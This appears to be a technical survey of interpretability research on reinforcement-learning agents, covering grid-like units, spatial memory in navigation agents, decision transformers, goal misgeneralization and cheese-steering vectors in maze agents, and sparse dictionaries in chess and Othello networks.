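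$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The Sokoban agent used its recurrent state to work on its plan, and a navigation agent can use one to record where it has been. A common type of recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which learned gates control what the network keeps and overwrites. A transformer instead receives a list of the most recent states, actions and rewards, called a context window, and its attention heads fetch information from any step in it.

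A recurrent network compresses past inputs into a hidden state as they arrive, so it may lose a detail that matters later. A transformer can access every input in its context window, but nothing earlier. The recurrent network's hidden state is also harder to interpret, because nothing in it marks which time step each value came from.

### Grid-like units

Much of the work on spatial memory in artificial neural networks began by comparing them with the brain. In rats and other mammals, a grid cell fires whenever the animal is at one of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists link these cells to path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements.

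Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's coordinates, given its speed and direction at each step. The training was supervised and used no reward. They then plotted each unit's average activity at every location in the arena. Some maps showed a regular lattice, while others showed bands or activity along a wall. The lattices followed the arena's shape and were rectangular in a square arena, whereas a rat's are usually hexagonal even in a square one.

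Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, reported units whose activity formed hexagonal patterns across a square arena. Their LSTM was trained to predict the activity of simulated place cells, each of which is active around one spot, and of cells that encode head direction. A layer of 512 units sat between the LSTM and these outputs, and dropout silenced a random half of them at each training step. The researchers identified grid-like units with a gridness score, which compares a unit's spatial pattern with rotated copies of itself. A hexagonal lattice matches itself after a turn of 60 degrees but not after one of 30. Of the 512 units, 129 scored higher than shuffled versions of their maps. The proportion was similar in 100 repeated training runs, but no grid-like units appeared without dropout.

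They then connected this network to a second LSTM, which chose actions and was trained by reinforcement learning. Whenever the agent reached a hidden goal, the second LSTM received a stored copy of the 512 activations at that place (the goal code). When the researchers replaced this code with the one for another location, the agent went straight there and circled it. This amounts to activation patching, and it shows that the goal code is enough to direct the agent, but it does not isolate the role of the grid-like units.

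Banino and colleagues used ablation to test how much the grid-like units mattered. When they silenced the most grid-like quarter of the units in the goal code, the average score was 126.1, compared with 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter and 151.7 when they silenced units with patchy but irregular maps. Silencing the grid-like units therefore did more harm, but the score was only about 17% lower than in the other two cases. The researchers suggest that the effect was small because the agents had trained with incomplete goal codes and could adapt to gaps.

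### The dispute over where the grids come from

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to test whether path integration by itself leads networks to develop grid cells, as these results seemed to show. Most learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few had even one unit with a high grid score. Whether grids appeared depended on the format of the training target. Networks that had to output coordinates or simple bumps of place-cell activity did not develop them. Grids appeared when each target was a bump with a surrounding ring of suppressed activity, a shape that real place cells do not have.

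The reason lies in the spatial frequencies of the target. For a bump of width $\sigma_E$ and height $\alpha_E$, minus a wider bump of width $\sigma_I$ and height $\alpha_I$, the strength of frequency $k$ is

$$\tilde f(k) = \alpha_E\sigma_E\, e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I\, e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

The second term can shift the strongest frequency from zero, where there is no repeating pattern, to one with a particular wavelength. A network that has to reproduce the target efficiently will then favour waves of that length, and three such waves at 60-degree angles add up to a hexagonal lattice. The researcher's choice of target width therefore sets the grid spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that networks developed only one spacing, whereas rats have several, and that grids disappeared when the targets varied in field size and number of fields, as real place cells do.

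This criticism was aimed mainly at the theory that Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They found hexagonal grids in three different architectures, provided that the targets had a suppressed surround and the units could not be negative. Targets with broad bumps and no surround gave square lattices. They also found that the units in the earlier work by Banino and colleagues had no higher grid scores than smoothed random noise. One of the three architectures developed the same grids even though it received no velocity signal and did no path integration. That fits their theory, but it also supports the objection that the targets produce the grids.

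According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already explained the dependence on targets, that plain bumps also give lattices with the right settings, and that the grids survive changes in the target's width. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that Sorscher and colleagues had varied the width only from 11 to 13 cm. When they tested widths between 8 and 20 cm, grids appeared at some widths and not at others. The code released with the reply did produce lattices from plain bumps, but these lattices were square, and they vanished with less dropout or a different optimiser while the network still tracked its position well.

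In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute. They consider sensitivity to settings a minor problem, since the brain might use the settings that work, and the unrealistic place cells a much more serious one. In their view, models reproduce several sets of aligned grid cells when they combine path integration with limits on neural activity and a requirement that positions be precise and non-linearly decodable. So path integration is probably part of the explanation for grid cells, but it is not sufficient. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a trained model that integrates its path without any grid cells.

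For interpretability, it matters more whether the networks use their grid-like units. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) removed units from a network of the type Sorscher and colleagues had built, trained in three environments. Removing the units with the highest grid scores hurt path integration about as much as removing random ones. Removing a group of 604 units, most of which responded in bands, hurt it far more, and with 200 of them gone the network could hardly track its position. Only 56 of the 604 were also among the 604 most grid-like units, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance. These results don't contradict the ablation by Banino and colleagues, who removed units from the goal description, not from the network that tracks position.

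### Maps in the memory of blind agents

None of the networks that developed grids learned them from reward. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested what reward alone would produce. Their agents moved through 3D replicas of real houses towards a goal, and earned reward for getting closer to it and for reaching it. The agents had no vision or touch. At each step they received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start. They therefore did not need to integrate their path, but they had to find the walls by bumping into them.

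The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never visited. Their efficiency averaged 62.9%, measured as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, with failures counted as zero. A simple algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets averaged 46%, even when given the direction to turn at each wall. An agent with a depth camera reached 83%.

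The agents mostly followed walls, which requires noticing collisions. They had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on the LSTM's memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. A probe using ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%.

Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the memory reached by recomputing it at each step from only the last $k$ observations. With $k = 1$ the agents almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until $k$ was about 1,000, which covered an average of 89 metres of walking. Restarting the memory this way could itself harm an agent trained with full memory, but agents trained with a 256-step limit also did worse than those with unlimited memory.

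In one experiment, after an agent had reached its goal, a second agent began from the first one's starting position with a copy of its final hidden state. The second agent had trained to use such memories but had never been in the house. Its efficiency was 85.0%, against 62.9% for the first agent, and it took shortcuts where the first had wandered along walls. When the second agent started with an empty memory instead, its efficiency was 13 points lower, so the copied memory explains only part of the 22-point difference between the two agents. A memory from an untrained network that had followed the same path gave no benefit.

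These shortcuts need not come from a map. The researchers also trained decoders to recover the agent's past positions, and these did worse on detours that looped back on themselves, so the agent seems to forget its detours. A memory that held only the route without these detours would also make the second trip shorter. It is harder to explain in this way why the memory helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the goal back to the start, or why some shortcuts crossed places that the first agent had never visited.

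A separate network could also draw a floor plan from the final hidden state, covering places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. Its overlap with the real plan (the area in both divided by the area in either) averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memories from an untrained network. The map is rough, and part of it comes from what the decoder learned about houses in general, such as that a wall often has another one parallel to it. The researchers did not alter the map in the hidden state to see whether the agent would change course. The transplant shows that the memory as a whole affects navigation, but it does not show which part of the memory is responsible.

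Agents with a depth camera showed no convincing sign of such maps. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that networks build maps only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the next doorway may have an easier way to navigate.

### Spatial memory in more recent agents

Later studies support the idea that the task and the inputs determine what kind of spatial memory develops. The agent in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) has a memory that passes each input along a chain of units, so a brief signal stays available for many steps. In a maze with few visual cues, it beat an LSTM when only about 2.5% of its inputs were active at a time, but not when the inputs were dense. As it learned, its units came to respond to particular places, as place cells do. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive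 Coding* (2025), grid-like units appeared in networks trained on prediction. When two agents explored together, some units were often most active while both were moving, which the paper interprets as encoding a relation between the agents rather than a place.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that their foraging agents did much worse when a network without memory replaced the recurrent one. Removing about 90% of the recurrent network's weights during training did not reduce the agents' performance, and in some cases made positions easier to decode.

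A hidden state can also carry over from one attempt to the next. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), an agent that reached the goal of a random maze went back to the start with its hidden state intact. It took shorter routes on later attempts, though its weights did not change. The paper acknowledges that the shorter routes alone do not show whether the agent had remembered a sequence of moves or the layout of the maze.

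### How a decision transformer learns

A decision transformer keeps the past in its context window. Its training data are recordings of other agents, written as a sequence of three kinds of token:

$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots), \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go, the total reward that the recorded agent went on to collect from step $t$ until the end of the episode. Training minimises the prediction error on the recorded actions:

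$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t \mid \dots, \hat R_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \hat R_t, s_t\right)$$

A decision transformer is trained by supervised learning, since it never tries an action or learns from the consequences. It learns which action an agent took in a given state when the episode went on to earn a given reward. To get good play, a user enters a high return-to-go at the start and subtracts each reward as it arrives. A low starting value should make the network play like a bad agent. Interpretability researchers can therefore compare imitations of good and bad agents without changing the network's weights.

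### A one-layer decision transformer in MiniGrid

Researchers studied the internals of such a network on a task from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It earns up to 1 point for reaching a green square, with less for taking longer. If it hits a wall or one of several randomly moving obstacles, it loses 1 point and the game ends. The recordings came from an agent at various stages of its reinforcement learning.

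The transformer had one layer with two attention heads, followed by a small feed-forward network (MLP). The researchers left out the usual rescaling between steps, so the score for each action was a sum of contributions from the state embedding, the heads and the MLP. They mostly tracked the score for "forward" minus the score for "right".

The state embedding affects this difference directly, before any attention. MiniGrid describes each square by code numbers for its object and colour, and the network received these as plain quantities. For the square in front of the agent, the contribution was about 0.27 times the object code minus 0.742 times the colour code:

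| Square in front | Object code | Colour code | Push towards "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

The embedding alone therefore steers the agent away from walls and towards the goal, but it does almost nothing to steer it away from obstacles. This is partly because an obstacle's object code is three quarters the value of a goal's.

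Avoiding obstacles depends on the second head. The network reads its action from the position of the state token, so the return token can affect the action only if a head moves its information there. When the square ahead is empty, the second head attends to the return token, whose embedding favours "forward" more strongly the higher the requested return. When an obstacle is ahead, the head attends more to the state token, where a high object code lowers the score for "forward". The MLP amplifies the result. With this head ablated, the agent ran into obstacles even when the requested return was 0.9.

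The first head matters when the requested return is −1. The agent then normally avoids the goal, because entering it would earn a positive reward. With the first head ablated, the agent entered the goal from above. To make it enter from the left, the researchers had to ablate the MLP instead. The network thus avoids the goal through a set of responses to particular views rather than a single mechanism.

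The return token sometimes has very little influence. Hitting a wall is the easiest way to earn −1, yet the agent avoided walls even when asked for a return of −1, because the state embedding's effect does not depend on the requested return. The return token's embedding also barely distinguishes left from right. As the requested return increased, the rewards that the agent earned followed an S-shaped curve, since the network had mainly learned three kinds of behaviour, for returns near −1, 0 and 1.

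The researchers present this as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence, and they adjusted the training to make the network easier to interpret. The network's context contained only the current return-to-go and state, so the analysis doesn't show how a decision transformer uses its memory.

### Learning from rewards in the context

Besides looking up past events, some trained transformer agents with longer contexts improve at an unfamiliar task as the context fills with experience, even though their weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, and a common hypothesis is that the network runs a learning algorithm during its forward pass.

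Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, support this hypothesis for one task, policy evaluation. The transformer receives a record of states and rewards and has to predict the value of another state. Temporal-difference learning solves this with the same error $\delta$ that trains a critic, the gap between the expected value and what the next step revealed. If the value estimate is a weighted sum of a state's features, $w^\top\phi$, one update over the whole record is

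$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_{i}\left(R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top\phi_{i+1} - w_l^\top\phi_i\right)\phi_i$$

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives transformer weights with which each layer performs one update, so $l$ counts layers instead of the usual rounds of training. Each input column except the last holds one recorded step: the features of a state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. The last column holds the state whose value is being estimated. Attention compares features across columns and changes only the bottom entry of each column. In the columns for recorded steps, this entry starts as the reward and becomes the current error $\delta$. In the last column, it accumulates the negative of the value estimate.

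For example, a corridor might have two squares, A and then B, with a reward of 1 for leaving B and a discount of 0.9. Each square has its own feature, and all values start at zero. The first layer computes an error of 1 at B and 0 at A, so B's value becomes 1. In the second layer, the error at A is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, so A's value becomes 0.9. In a longer corridor, each additional layer would carry the reward's effect back one more square, so in this scheme a deeper network can connect a state with more distant rewards.

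Such a construction proves only that a transformer can run the algorithm. Wang and colleagues also claim that transformers learn it when trained on policy evaluation, and they support this with experiments and theory. However, their transformers predict values under a fixed policy and do not choose actions. An agent that gets better at a new task might compute similar errors, or it might recognise which of its training tasks the new one resembles. If it computes errors as the construction does, they should appear at the positions of past steps and shrink from layer to layer as the value estimates settle, and changing one of them should change the agent's later choices.

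## How goals are represented in maze-solving agents

Even if an agent's memory contains a map of a maze, where the agent goes depends on the goal it has learned to pursue. Its training may be consistent with more than one goal. For example, if agents are rewarded for reaching a coin that is at the right-hand end of every training level, an agent that runs to the coin earns the same reward as one that simply runs right. Their behavior differs only on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

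### Agents that run past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on four games and then changed what the agents encountered.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze I | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
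| Maze II | A yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 mazes |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Only chests earned a reward in the last game, so half the keys in the test were useless. The Maze II figure leaves out mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

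An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it often. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The mazes required more variation, as agents kept using location as a guide until the region near the corner where the cheese could appear was quite large.

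The actor and the critic also learned different things. The CoinRun critic gave higher values near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall and kept running right, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. Based on the critic's values alone, one would have expected the agent to stop there.

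To call this a wrong goal, and not just a failure, one needs a criterion for pursuing a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

An agent's behavior can be explained in two ways: it is pursuing some reward function $R$, or it is following a fixed rule $d$ without any goal. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or rule is before the behavior is observed. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation fits better on average. In a small grid world, this criterion gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the old goal position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. The sums over rewards and rules quickly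 become intractable in larger environments.

### A network with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. The network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. Unlike the Sokoban network, which develops a plan over several ticks, it has no memory and chooses each move in one forward pass.

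In training, the cheese was in a random free square of the 5 × 5 block at the top right of the maze. Going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward, so the network had to learn to respond to the cheese, at least when it was nearby. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and occasionally to neither.

Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three distances predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line.

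An agent guided only by path length would ignore straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. The evidence is fairly weak, because the two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated and dropping straight-line distance only lowered accuracy to 81.7%. The coefficient for straight-line distance was also zero or had the opposite sign in four of the 13 networks they compared.

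### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 whose positive activations followed the cheese when they moved it. They patched these channels with activations from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%, so the channels also carry some other information that affects behaviour.

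The contrast was weaker when averaged over all the free squares of 30 mazes. Patching from mazes with randomly placed cheese changed the action probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Patching 11 random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Many squares have only one sensible way forward, which may dilute the effect.

The most striking experiment changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues set a point in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this control, they took the shortest path from the start to the target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its $t$ moves:

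$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i|s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Editing channel 55 gave an average per-move probability of 0.647 across all the squares of 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These are not success rates, since an agent that makes each move on a ten-step path with a probability of 0.647 takes the whole path without a detour only 1.3% of the time. It may still arrive after hesitating or turning back, which the measure does not count.

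The edits controlled the agent less well when the target square was farther from the route between the start, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner. They made the agent more likely to reach squares at every distance from this route, but it was unlikely to reach distant squares without them. When Mini and colleagues patched in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent still usually went to the top right. Moving the cheese steered the agent better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese's location.

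### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent with differences between activations. For the cheese vector, they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent at the start both times:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = h(\text{maze with cheese}) - h(\text{maze without cheese})$$

If a layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector would be their difference, (1, 1). Subtracting it at the starting square gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. Elsewhere in the maze, the match may not be exact, because the activations change as the agent moves while the vector stays the same. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square.

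A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. This makes sense if the vector consists largely of maps with a signal where the cheese was. Subtracting it when the cheese is elsewhere removes a signal from the wrong place and leaves the signal at the cheese's actual position. One point in a channel covers about one and a half maze squares, which may explain why small shifts in the cheese's position don't matter. The vector seems to work by hiding cheese at a particular location, not by reducing a general attraction to cheese. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector made the agent behave differently from when the cheese was absent. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the network already detects the cheese well enough.

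The researchers computed the top-right vector by opening a path to the extreme top-right corner of a maze and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the modified one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go all the way to the corner, in some cases where it would otherwise have stopped in a dead end. Subtracting it did not make the agent avoid the corner. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes.

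Turner, who supervised the project, reports that top-right vectors often transfer between mazes, but one from a small maze could send the agent to the middle of a larger one. Small mazes fill only part of the image, so the vector may represent a position in the image rather than a corner of the maze. At 20 times the vector's normal strength, the agent's moves no longer made sense. Turner also found that the cheese vector technique worked on all the other networks in the series that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for one that rarely did.

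### What counts as finding a goal

The target's location can be decoded from channel 55, which counts as finding a goal under one definition. But a network can encode a target's location without pursuing the target. When the patched channels indicated cheese far from the corner, the agent often did not move toward it.

A goal decoded from a network's activations may also be another agent's goal. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a transformer learned to predict the recorded behaviour of agents in a grid world without being told their subgoals. Linear probes could read the current subgoal from the transformer's activations, and their accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. This subgoal is the recorded agent's, and the transformer needs it to predict that agent's behaviour, whether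 or not the transformer has any goal of its own.

Causal control is a stricter standard, and the channel edits partly meet it. But an edit to channel 55 may change only where in the maze the network registers cheese, so the agent still seeks cheese but goes to the wrong place. This distinction may mean little in a network that reacts to each image separately, because it may have no separate component that makes cheese attractive. An edit that made the agent pursue a different kind of object, wherever it was, would be better evidence of a changed goal.

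An interpretation of the network is most useful for safety if it predicts the network's choices in new environments. The 82.4% accuracy came from measurements of the maze rather than the network's activations. A goal detector would be more useful if running it on an agent in familiar mazes could predict what the agent would do when the cheese moved.

### Can goals be read from internals at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They argue that goals are multiply realisable, so different systems, or different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in very different ways. A probe that recognises one implementation may miss the others. They also argue that goals depend partly on the world outside the agent. For example, a mouse might search for cheese while representing only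 "something yellow". Their further argument is that goals can always be described more specifically, as wanting to win a tennis match differs from wanting to win it quickly.

Rajcic and Søgaard support the first argument with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then tested whether linear and non-linear classifiers could identify a network's task from its raw weights. Both kinds performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' own biases might explain this, but they conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

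This is weak evidence about probes of activations. For example, a network might multiply its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both multiply it by −6. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can separate the first two settings from the last two, but running the network on the input 1 gives 6 or −6. A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply the two weights, but larger networks have far more equivalent sets of weights, and 1,000 examples may be too few to learn from. A probe of activations avoids much of this problem because it is trained on one network while that network processes known inputs. The networks in the experiment also sorted data points and took no actions, so it is doubtful that they had goals.

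The result is a reason not to expect one detector to work on every network. Channel 55 has no special meaning in a network trained separately, and even within the maze network, 11 channels did not explain all the cheese-seeking.

The argument about descriptions is harder to answer. Before the test in Maze II, "go to the yellow line" and "go to anything yellow" described the agent equally well. A probe trained to locate the target in those mazes would fit both descriptions, so it would not show whether the agent would choose the gem or the red line. Still, that choice is a matter of fact, and a detector can be right or wrong about it even if no single description of the goal is correct.

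### Agents whose preferences researchers can measure

Testing a goal detector requires agents whose preferences researchers can establish independently. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Some agents learned one goal and others learned two in succession, and some trained with a distractor object present. They then offered each agent all 276 pairings of 24 objects, 100 times each, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

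The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. For the 108 agents trained without distractors, a single score per object correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the pairs held out from fitting, which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second.

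Brown and Young model this with a few hidden values, $w$. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $\phi \cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ describes how readily agents learn each feature and how much they confuse features. Training on a goal raises its value to a fixed level, $1/\tau$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^\top\phi\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi$$

Suppose an agent learns all features equally well without confusing them, and training on a goal continues until the values of its features add up to 2. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, "red" already provides 1 of the 2 points, so training adds only 0.5 each to "red" and "diamond". The agent ends up with values of 1.5 for "red", 1 for "cross" and 0.5 for "diamond". It still values crosses, and it values diamonds less than if it had never been trained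 on the red cross.

The model was fitted only to agents that had learned a single goal, but it also predicted the choices of agents that had learned two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains little of the variation. Each agent had only one training run. The hidden values are inferred from behaviour, so they need not correspond to anything in the activations. These agents provide thousands of measured choices for testing a goal detector, including some that reflect preferences left over from earlier training. The model is also a useful baseline, because a detector adds little if it predicts choices no better than the training history does.

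Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its stand-in require different behaviour. If this share is 1%, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the maximum average return, so ordinary training may barely correct it. They instead trained agents on levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level $\theta$ and the agent's own:

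$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that ignores displaced cheese has high regret on levels that contain it, so a program that selects high-regret levels will choose them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent that nearly minimises its worst-case regret also performs nearly optimally on any mix of the available levels.

Ordinary training needed such levels to make up about 10% of the training levels in a cheese maze and in a version of Keys and Chests, and about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The best regret-based method succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible return, which is rarely available outside simple games. When it had to estimate that return in Keys and Chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

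These experiments produce agents that all find cheese in the corner but behave differently when it is moved. A detector could examine the agents only in mazes with cheese in the corner and predict which ones will go to the cheese when it is elsewhere. The agents compared should be trained by the same method, because otherwise the detector might distinguish them by training method instead of by goal.

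Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a case where the goal comes from a prompt. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in grids written as text. A small neural network probe identified what was in each square from the model's activations before it began reasoning. Its accuracy was about 70%, rising to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on those grids. The decoded maps usually placed the goal within two squares of its real position.

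On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, slightly fewer than on the real grid. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this suggests that many mistakes come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, some of the agreement could be due to chance, since open grids often allow two equally good moves.

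Another decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it, although reasoning made the map harder to decode. Predictions of the first five moves were correct 7.3% of the time before reasoning, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

The evidence for causal control is weaker. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes decoded the map did not change the model's behaviour. Patching changed it only when applied to all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

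The experiment also included grids with a key but no door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. A detector should be able to find this distraction, but one that reported only the goal named in the prompt would miss it.

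## Sparse features and circuits in game-playing networks

The cheese channels in the maze network were fairly easy to find because they tracked a visible object and the layer had only 128 channels. In larger networks, researchers often use sparse dictionaries, such as SAEs, to look for features. But a dictionary produces features whether or not they mean anything, and people can find a pattern in almost any set of examples. In board games, researchers can check a feature's label with a short program that tests whether the label is true of a position.

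### Scoring a dictionary against the board

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) turned this check into a score in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They studied two transformers trained to predict the next move in written game records, without any reward. One trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs and flip the opposing discs caught between their own. Neither network received the board as input, but linear probes could read it from their activations. The researchers listed yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and measured how well SAE features matched them.

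A feature counts as on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction $t$ of its maximum. Its precision is the share of those cases in which the property is true. Its recall is the share of cases with the property in which the feature is on. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is high only if both are high. Coverage takes the best single feature for each property $g$ in the list $G$ and averages the scores:

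$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\, \max_{i,\,t}\, F_1(i,t;\,g)$$

where $i$ runs over the SAE's features. Board reconstruction lets features work together. It predicts that a property is true if any feature with at least 95% precision for it is on, and then scores the whole predicted board.

| Score | SAE, untrained network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
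| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gap between the SAEs' two scores suggests that the SAEs split properties into special cases. For example, three features might respond only when there is a knight on f3, each in a different third of those positions. Each feature would have a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅓, so the best F1 would be only 0.5, but together the three would detect the knight every time.

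These scores were also higher for SAEs with 8,192 features than for those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures of sparsity and how well the network predicted moves from the reconstructed activations. However, the researchers choose which properties to score, so a dictionary gets no credit for finding a real feature that they didn't list.

Results depend heavily on the choice of dictionary. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, compared eight types of SAE on the Othello network, matching their sparsity at roughly 180 to 260 features at a time. Board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, though some types may have been far from their best at settings chosen to match sparsity. Even so, when an SAE fails to find a feature, this may reflect the SAE more than the network.

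### Replacing Leela's layers

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* builds sparse substitutes for every layer of BT4 to trace how the network gets from the board to a move. BT4 is a larger Leela network than the one Jenner and colleagues studied. Without search, it solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles from Lichess and 70.7% of mates in five.

Like the smaller network, BT4 has 15 layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. A transcoder imitates the feed-forward step:

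$$z = \text{TopK}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D z + b_D$$

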